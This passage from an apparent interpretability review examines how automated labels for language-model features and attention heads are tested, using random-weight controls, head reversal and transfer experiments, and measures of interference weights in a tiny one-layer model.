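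Most features could be predicted well with around 100 rules each, though the results were worse in higher layers. This is a real test because the rules sometimes failed, but it is more lenient than it sounds. The positive examples all come from the feature's strongest activations, so the rules face few borderline cases. If a set of rules never predicts that a feature is active, the researchers count its precision (the share of positive predictions that are right) as perfect. A hundred rules also give far more detail than a one-line name for a head.

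Friedman and colleagues also found from the rules that some tokens stop a feature from responding to its usual pattern, an effect that lists of top examples tend to hide. In their illustration, a Canadian city followed by "speaks" promotes "English", but "Montreal" followed by "speaks" doesn't. They report such exceptions for more than a quarter of features even in the first layer. GPT-4o's 150 pairs contain only the outputs that a head raises, so a description based on them can't include what the head suppresses.

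### High scores for models with random weights

A control with random weights does exist for automated descriptions of features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026. Besides the normal trained models, it uses four altered versions:

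- models with all weights replaced by random numbers that match the mean and variance of each trained matrix;
- the same, but with the trained embeddings and unembeddings left in place;
- the models' own starting weights, from before any training;
- a control that keeps the trained weights but gives a token a new random embedding every time it occurs.

For each autoencoder, Llama-3.1-70B described 100 randomly chosen features, and a test called fuzzing scored the descriptions. The test marks tokens in passages, sometimes where the feature is active and sometimes where it isn't. The model then reads the description and judges which passages have the right tokens marked. The score is the probability that it ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

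In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the randomized models overlapped with those for the trained model, while the control stayed near 0.5. The paper shows the averages only as curves, but it lists scores for some randomly sampled features. Sixteen from the trained model average 0.85, and four from the first and fifth layers of the control range from 0.46 to 0.57. The gap between trained and randomized models was wider in the smallest models. The overall result changed little when the researchers varied the size of the autoencoders or trained some of them on ten times as much data.

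A common reply is that the random models score well only because their features are trivial. Even a random network gives each token a consistent vector, so an autoencoder can learn a feature that responds only to "trainers" or "Stark". "Active on this word" is easy to write and verify as a description. Data from Heap and colleagues support this. They found that each feature's activity was concentrated on fewer tokens in the randomized models than in the trained ones, where the spread increased with depth. Some trained features responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions, and the random models produced no such features.

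The reply explains the result, but if an average can be high because the features are trivial, a high average is still poor evidence that the features are interesting. Heap and colleagues claim only this. They don't argue that autoencoders fail to find learned features in trained models, and they acknowledge that they tested one family of models and used one model for the descriptions. They also mention two earlier studies, one of a one-layer language model and one of chess-playing models, in which trained and random networks were easier to tell apart.

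Their printed examples also show that a wrong description can score high. One feature in the first layer of the trained Pythia-6.9B responds to the fragment "Kre" in names such as Kreep and Kreiger. Llama described it as responding to prefixes or words that start with "Re" and suggest repetition or renewal. This description scored 0.961 because the test only required picking out the right tokens among the wrong ones, and it was close enough to do that. In a model with fully random weights, one feature's top examples all contain "Stark", but Llama described the feature as responding to nouns for people or things with authority over something.

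A version of the single-token problem also occurs with heads, because the tokens listed for even a random head can be several spellings of one word, which a labeller can describe accurately. A simple counterpart to the spread that Heap and colleagues measured would be the number of different words left after merging the spellings.

### Checking a head's topic by intervening

Another way to check a head's claimed role is to change its output in a running model. In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) first look for heads whose outputs relate to a topic. They record a head's outputs on many prompts and try to approximate them with a combination of a few unembedding vectors. At each step, the method adds the token whose vector best matches what is still unexplained across all prompts, then refits the whole combination. For one head in Mistral-7B, the first five tokens were "December",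 "July", "April", "October" and "February".

Such lists are just as easy to label, but Basile and colleagues don't use them in their main experiments. They start from a list of words for a topic, such as country names, and rank heads by how much of their output those words can reproduce. They then reverse the sign of the top heads' outputs and see what changes. For comparison, they do the same to ten random sets of heads, each with as many heads in each layer as the top set.

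On trivia questions, reversing 8 of Mistral's 1,024 heads noticeably reduced performance when the answer was a country. Performance on other questions declined more gradually, and reversing random heads made no significant difference. The researchers had chosen the 8 heads using separate training questions. They also tried a simpler method, which picks the heads that give country names the highest average logits. Reversing those heads reduced performance equally on both kinds of question, so they mattered for answering trivia but had no special connection to countries.

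A test on toxic text included held-out words. Basile and colleagues took a list of offensive words from Mistral's own responses, used some of them to choose heads, and set others aside. After they reversed the chosen heads, the words they had set aside also became less frequent. The heads therefore affect more of the topic than the words used to find them. A separate classifier counted toxic responses to two sets of prompts, RealToxicityPrompts and TET. The figures are relative to the unaltered model:

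| Prompts | Heads reversed | Chosen by rebuilding outputs | Chosen by average logit | Random heads, same layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts | 8 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.02 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 32 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 1.13 |
| TET | 8 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| TET | 32 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.95 |

The chosen heads clearly have more effect than random ones, but with 8 heads on TET the simpler selection method works slightly better. Reversal is also a harsher intervention than removal, because removing an output h changes the stream by −h, while reversing it changes the stream by −2h and makes the head write the opposite of its normal output. The results show that these heads can steer a topic, but may overstate how much the model usually depends on them.

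Results from the same method in a vision-language model suggest that a label taken from one task can be too narrow. Intervening on heads chosen for recognizing handwritten digits also disrupted recognition of house numbers and traffic signs. Basile and colleagues suggest that these heads process numbers more generally. An analyst who tested only handwriting would have had no reason to choose the broader label.

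Matching random heads by layer may not be enough for tests like these. Kadir and Sonntag ran a second control in which each random head also gave the image about as much attention as the head it replaced. One of their chosen sets beat all 20 random sets matched on both layer and attention, but not all 20 matched on layer alone, so the conclusion could depend on which control a researcher ran.

### A stress test of head roles

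Even when a head passes several causal tests, its claimed role may not carry over to a new prompt. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, separates four kinds of evidence that researchers often combine:

- necessity: removing the head damages the task;
- decodability: a simple classifier can read task information from the head's output;
- reversal: putting back the head's original output repairs the damage in the same prompt;
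- transfer: moving the head's output into a different prompt makes the model carry out the original prompt's operation there.

He tested heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. The tasks were arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times. Using ablation, he found sets of five heads that were important mainly for one type of task in 13 of 18 combinations of model and task, counting factual recall as a sixth task. Classifiers given these heads' outputs could identify the type of task with 76% to 93% accuracy.

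Clock times in Qwen looked like a strong case. Removing the five chosen heads reduced the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, dividing its probability by about 6.5. The largest effect on any other task was 0.486. Restoring the top-ranked head's original output while the model read the prompt reversed 82% of the damage. By the usual standards, an analyst might say that this head supplies the information about which operation on times to perform.

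Quirke then copied the head's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209, multiplying its probability by about 3.4. As a control, he copied the output from a prompt with the same operation as the target, and the rise was even larger, at 1.338. The head was carrying general information about the source prompt, and nothing in the result was specific to addition. Without the control, the first result would have looked like a successful transfer.

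The paper lists eight heads or sets of heads that had passed the other three tests by repairing the damage at the prompt. None transferred an operation cleanly. In five cases the effect was close to zero or went the wrong way, and in three it was broad, as with the clock times. The list is representative rather than complete, because Quirke ran the full transfer test on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computational task. Some of the listed cases overlap, since a head can appear both alone and as part of its set.

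A failed transfer could also mean that the method is too weak to detect a transferable state. Quirke checked this by adding a known task direction to Qwen's residual stream. This raised the success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt didn't specify a task, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly specified a different one. In a small model trained on addition and subtraction, a similar intervention overrode the requested operation in one of three training runs, and the other two were inconclusive. The method can therefore detect some transferable states, but neither check involved an attention head in a large model overriding an explicit request, so Quirke doesn't rule out such a head.

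These tests don't directly contradict a label read from an OV table. Quirke chose heads by ablation and asked whether they select an operation, whereas the table describes what a head writes once it attends to a given token. To check the time-period head, an analyst could find ordinary sentences in which it attends to "decade", which isn't among the printed input words, and measure whether removing the head lowers the probability of "century" more than removing other heads from the same layer does.

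## When the largest entry does nothing useful: a one-layer model measured in 2026

Elhelo and Geva tested their relation heads by removing whole heads. This removes every entry in a head's table at once, so the result can't show which entries mattered. In a small enough model, researchers can measure the effect of removing a single entry, as Turner, Wu and Batson do in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They were looking for interference weights, which connect meaningful units but are irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions.

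### A model small enough to write out in full

The model has one layer, with four attention heads of dimension 64 and an MLP. It represents each position with 256 numbers and has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and 2.9 million parameters. It was trained on about 98 million tokens of English text and code.

A single hidden unit of an MLP often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it a poor unit to read. Turner and colleagues therefore trained a transcoder, a wider layer that imitates the MLP using 4,096 features, most of which should be inactive at any moment. The imitation isn't perfect, so they add the missing part back when they run the model, but they don't score it. They then multiplied out every route between tokens, positions, features and outputs:

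| From | To | Route | Connections (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens and positions | Output tokens | Direct | 21.0 |
| Tokens and positions | Features | Direct | 21.0 |
| Features | Output tokens | Direct | 16.8 |
| Tokens and positions | Output tokens | OV matrices of the four heads | 83.9 |
| Tokens and positions | Features | OV matrices of the four heads | 83.9 |
| Tokens and positions | Tokens and positions | QK matrices of the four heads | 104.9 |

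The first row contains the direct table E U. The fourth row contains the familiar OV tables, with extra rows for the 1,024 positions in the text. There are about 331 million connections in total, over 100 times the number of parameters.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues ask how much each connection changes the model's predictions, and whether the change makes them better or worse.

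They call the amount of change effectiveness. It estimates the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the connection:

effectiveness = ½ E[Var_p(a)].

Here a is the list of amounts the connection adds to the logits, and p is the list of probabilities the model gives to the possible next tokens. Var_p is the variance of a, weighting each token by its probability, and E is the average over positions in the text. If a connection raised every logit equally, the variance would be zero.

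A connection of size w that affects only one output token j has a simpler formula:

effectiveness = ½ w² E[s² p_j(1 − p_j)].

s measures how active the source is. For a direct connection, s is 1 when the source token is the current token and 0 otherwise. For an entry in an OV table, s is the share of attention that the head gives to the source token. Even a large OV entry therefore scores zero if the head never attends to its source token.

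The factor p_j(1 − p_j) is close to zero when the output token has almost no chance of coming next. Suppose one connection adds 5 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.00001, and another adds 1 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.2. When their sources are active, the larger connection contributes about 0.000125 to the average, while the smaller one contributes 0.08, or 640 times as much.

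Helpfulness is the average change in the model's loss when the connection is removed. It is positive if the loss rises, which means that the connection was helping. For a connection to a single output token,

helpfulness = E[ln(1 − p_j(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw·c],

where c is 1 if token j really does come next and 0 if it doesn't. When w is positive, the first term is negative, because removing the connection frees probability for other tokens. The second term is what the model loses when j was the right answer.

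In the example with a probability of 0.2 and a connection of size 1, removing the connection lowers the loss by 0.135 when another token comes next and raises it by 0.865 when j comes next. The connection therefore helps on average only if j comes next more than 13.5% of the time. Most connections help in some places and hurt in others, so it takes a lot of text to tell whether one helps on average. Turner and colleagues estimated effectiveness for all 331 million connections over 537 million tokens, but they measured helpfulness for only a sample of the connections, using a billion tokens.

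### From "IN" to "utions"

The main example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, in capitals in the title of an academic paper. When the model reaches "IN", it has to predict "E". The largest direct connection from "IN" goes to the output token "utions".

In the training set, "utions" never follows "IN", so c in the helpfulness formula is always 0. The second term then disappears and the first is always negative, so the connection makes the prediction worse every time "IN" occurs. The harm is tiny because other parts of the model make "utions" very unlikely. The connection is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective connections from "IN".

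Sorting the connections from "IN" by effectiveness puts "T" first, moves "E" up to second, and drops "utions" out of the top. The leading tokens are now all capitalized endings that could plausibly follow "IN". Sorting by measured helpfulness gives much the same order for these top few.

The original order was a poor guide partly because the sizes differ so little. The largest connection from "IN", to "utions", is only about three times the median size. The largest of 4,096 draws of normal noise would be five to six times the median, so "utions" doesn't stand out even compared with noise. Effectiveness varies far more, with the highest value about 10,000 times the median.

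The other routes are no easier to read from their top entries. At this point in the text, the top entry is " Mrs" for the direct route once the position is included, "ely" for the heads together, and "ATION" for the MLP. The model still correctly predicts "E" because "E" scores fairly high on all three, while each of those top entries scores too low on the other two.

### Why a model keeps a connection it can't use

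The direct table has rank at most 256, so the model can't set the entry for every pair of its 4,096 tokens separately. A similar constraint produces "keep … in bay" in the skip-trigrams. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) study this kind of constraint in networks small enough that the intended connections are known.

In one arrangement that these networks learn, five features share two dimensions as arrows of equal length spaced 72 degrees apart. The network is supposed to copy each feature to itself. The connection between two features is the dot product of their arrows, which is 1 for a feature with itself, 0.31 with its neighbours and −0.81 with the two features farther away. Only the connections of 1 are intended, but those of −0.81 are nearly as large in magnitude.

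These connections do no damage when only one feature is active. If the network subtracts 0.31 from every output and sets negative results to zero, the active feature comes out at 0.69 and the other four at zero. But if two features that are far apart are active together, each of their outputs is 1 − 0.81 − 0.31 = −0.12, so the network outputs zero for both. The connection therefore does little harm if the two features rarely occur together. Similarly, a large connection from "IN" to "utions" does little harm when nothing else makes "utions" likely after "IN".

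In the five-arrow case, a size threshold would still separate the intended connections from the rest. Olah and colleagues also built a network with 128 features in 16 dimensions, in which intended and unintended connections overlap in size, so no threshold can separate them. They consider this closer to what happens in language models.

Olah and colleagues also trained the same small network twice from different random starts. The intended connections were clearly positive both times, while the unintended ones in one network were unrelated to those in the other. This suggests checking a striking entry by retraining the model and seeing whether the entry returns. Direct tables would be easy to compare because both models share a vocabulary, but comparing attention-head tables would first require matching the heads between models. The check isn't conclusive, because interference became more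 regular when the small networks trained for longer. They describe all these results as very preliminary.

Interference weights are still part of the model. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that they are one cause of adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a model fail. An entry that does nothing on ordinary text could still affect the output on text chosen to exploit it.

### What the evidence covers for attention heads

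The connection from "IN" to "utions" is not an entry in a head's OV table. Neither are the connections in the paper's other worked examples, which concern three transcoder features. On the acetylcholine text, the heads prefer "ely", which looks odd because every letter so far has been a capital, but Turner and colleagues don't trace this preference to particular OV entries.

The evidence about heads comes from samples and from removing many connections at once. Turner and colleagues sampled 1,111 connections across all six groups and found the same pattern in each. The least effective connections made almost no difference to the loss, those of middling effectiveness were a mix of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. In every group, the most effective helpful connection was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. When they ranked connections by size instead,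 only some groups showed that gap.

They also removed connections in order, starting with either the least effective or the smallest. Removing the least effective first did less damage in every group except negative connections from features to outputs, and this held for the OV and QK tables too. Size is therefore a worse guide than effectiveness for heads as well, although this doesn't show how often the top entry of an OV row is useless. There is some reason to expect OV tables to have at least as much interference as the direct table, since each head passes information through 64 dimensions instead of 256.

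An analyst could also apply the simplified effectiveness formula to larger models. The average E[s² p_j(1 − p_j)] doesn't depend on w, so the analyst can collect it for every pair of tokens in one pass over the text and multiply by w²/2 afterwards. One head in GPT-2 small would need 2.5 billion running totals, or about 10 gigabytes at four bytes each. The result would cover only the head's direct effect on the output, so it would be most useful in the last layers. Like the table, it would also assume that the attended position holds a single token's embedding.

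### A coherent list with the wrong theme

Some large connections do help the model. One feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest connections raise the Chinese full stop and the bytes that begin Chinese characters. Its most negative ones lower tokens such as " European" and " fran". Sorting this feature's connections by effectiveness instead of size hardly changes the list. Turner and colleagues conclude that large connections aren't inherently misleading, but they aren't guaranteed to help.

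Another feature responds mainly to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest connections raise tokens in Arabic script. An analyst who read only those connections would see a clear pattern and might wrongly call this an Arabic feature. GPT-4o would probably give it the same label, and human annotators would probably agree that the pattern was there.

Each number in that list is correct, and the tokens do share a script, but this doesn't show that the feature's function is to predict Arabic. Those connections are ineffective and harmful, because Arabic seldom comes next when the feature is active. The training text was meant to be English and code, so training probably did little to keep Arabic tokens from drifting towards the feature's direction.

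Random baselines wouldn't reliably catch this, because tokens in one script may have similar vectors after training, so a cluster of Arabic tokens could easily pass. The only way to show that the pattern is useless to the model is to check it against text. Sorting by effectiveness moves the Arabic tokens down, but it leaves some of the most harmful connections mixed in with helpful ones.

A third feature is active on newlines, mostly in repeated blocks of code declarations. Position in the text contributes at most about 30% of what the feature needs to become active, even though its largest positive inputs come from position. This is because the direct input from position and the input from position through the heads nearly cancel. When one rises by 1, the other falls by 0.993 on average.

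The most effective inputs are the newline token and the whitespace tokens, whose connections are strongly negative. Attention supplies a similar signal at newlines and at other whitespace in code, and the negative connections stop the feature from activating at the other whitespace. A list of the most positive entries would omit this mechanism.

### Counting the connections that help

Turner and colleagues then tested how many connections the model could do without. Removing the least effective 45% raised the loss by only 0.0001 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms). Removing 70% raised it by about 0.01, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 1%, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. When they kept only 1%, or roughly as many connections as the original model has parameters, the model became much worse.

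In a random sample of 7,765 connections, 47.6% improved predictions on average, 12.7% had no effect, and about 40% made predictions worse on average. Many of the averages in this last group were too close to zero for the sign to be certain. The helpful share is still tens of percent if we count only connections whose 95% confidence interval lies above zero. If no connection had any effect, about 2.5% would pass that test by chance.

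Help outweighs harm by much more than these counts suggest. Across the sample, the positive values add up to about 13 times as much as the negative ones. Most connections of either kind have very little effect.

About 2.4% of connections account for 90% of the total helpfulness, and 13.6% account for 99%. The first figure rests on only about 190 sampled connections, and the sample could easily have missed the rarest and strongest ones, in which case the true concentration would be higher. Even so, 2.4% of the 331 million connections is about 8 million, almost three times the number of parameters in the model. Removing interference makes individual lists easier to read, but it still leaves too many connections for a person to manage.

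Effectiveness also varies continuously, with no gap between connections that matter and connections that don't, so any filtered list depends on a chosen threshold. The scores describe the removal of one connection at a time, and removing many together can have a different effect. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) addresses this by learning a ranking from joint removals. On a toy network with 128 by 128 connections, the learned ranking ordered the interference weights by helpfulness, and removing the worst of them brought the loss below that of the full network.

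### Scale, cost and the choice of units

These results come from one very small model, whose loss was still falling when training stopped. Longer training might remove some interference or make it more regular, and a larger model has more dimensions but also more to fit into them. Turner and colleagues report a related observation from a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, where many connections between features went unused across millions of tokens because the two features were never active together. They suspected interference at the time but had no further evidence.

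Repeating this measurement directly on large models would take too much computation. A model described with ten million features has 100 trillion possible connections between them, and measuring helpfulness means estimating the effect of removing each one. Turner and colleagues found that even the one-layer model required too much computation to do this in full. Scores based on how often both ends of a connection are active together require less computation and gave results similar to effectiveness.

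Turner and colleagues suspect that a better filter would not make their model much sparser, because the same computation can look dense in one set of units and sparse in another. A rule such as "a token that ends a word leads to one that begins a word" takes millions of entries in a token-pair table, but it could be a single connection between two suitable units. They also note that some of their transcoder features respond to several unrelated things, and that the four heads probably do too.

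One alternative is to train a model whose weights are mostly zero. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) finds that the set of parts such a model needs for a task is about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model with the same overall loss. However, understanding the sparse model doesn't directly explain the ordinary one.

### Units that span several heads

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) look for better units inside an already trained model with four layers, six heads per layer and 67 million parameters. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into simple parts, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. SVD does this too, but it finds directions from the matrix alone, whereas their method uses the directions' effect on the model's output. They aim to use as few parts as possible at each position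 in the text. The other parts must be removable in any combination, including combinations that an optimizer picks to do the most damage.

The method used about 10,000 parts, and an average of 205 mattered at any one position. In the attention layers, most parts spread over several heads. In the second layer, for example, one query part and one key part together direct attention to recent tokens. Removing the query part sharply reduced this attention in every head where it had been strong. The QK table of any one of these heads would show only some of this behaviour, mixed with whatever else the head does. Even the head that most resembled a "previous-token head" gave the previous token only about 60% of its attention.

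Bushnaq and colleagues also found parts that can respond strongly without affecting the output. One query part responds to linking verbs such as "is" and "seems", but removing it usually affects the output only when a word like "it" or "there" came earlier. A label based only on where it responds would therefore be too broad.

Bushnaq and colleagues give their clearest warning about selection with the sentence "The princess lost her crown", where the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". They searched for a small set of parts that could produce this prediction and found six, which raised the probability to 0.895. The six also made sense, since one route carried the information that a princess is female and another detected the verb. But when an optimizer chose which of the remaining parts to switch back on, the probability fell below 0.0005. Under the same test, a set of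 150 parts gave a probability of 0.443. The six parts were enough to produce the prediction, but they left out most of what keeps other words from becoming more likely than "her".

It is unclear whether such parts avoid interference. The full decomposition held up reasonably well under about 20 steps of this kind of optimization, but by 320 steps the model's output bore little relation to the original. Bushnaq and colleagues think that some such failures may come from random interference in parts the model isn't using, and that demanding complete robustness could rule out good explanations. Turner and colleagues expect connections between such parts to show similar interference, and the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) treats how to separate interference from intended connections as an open question. The decomposition also leaves out the embedding and unembedding matrices,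 whose product contains direct connections like the one from "IN" to "utions".
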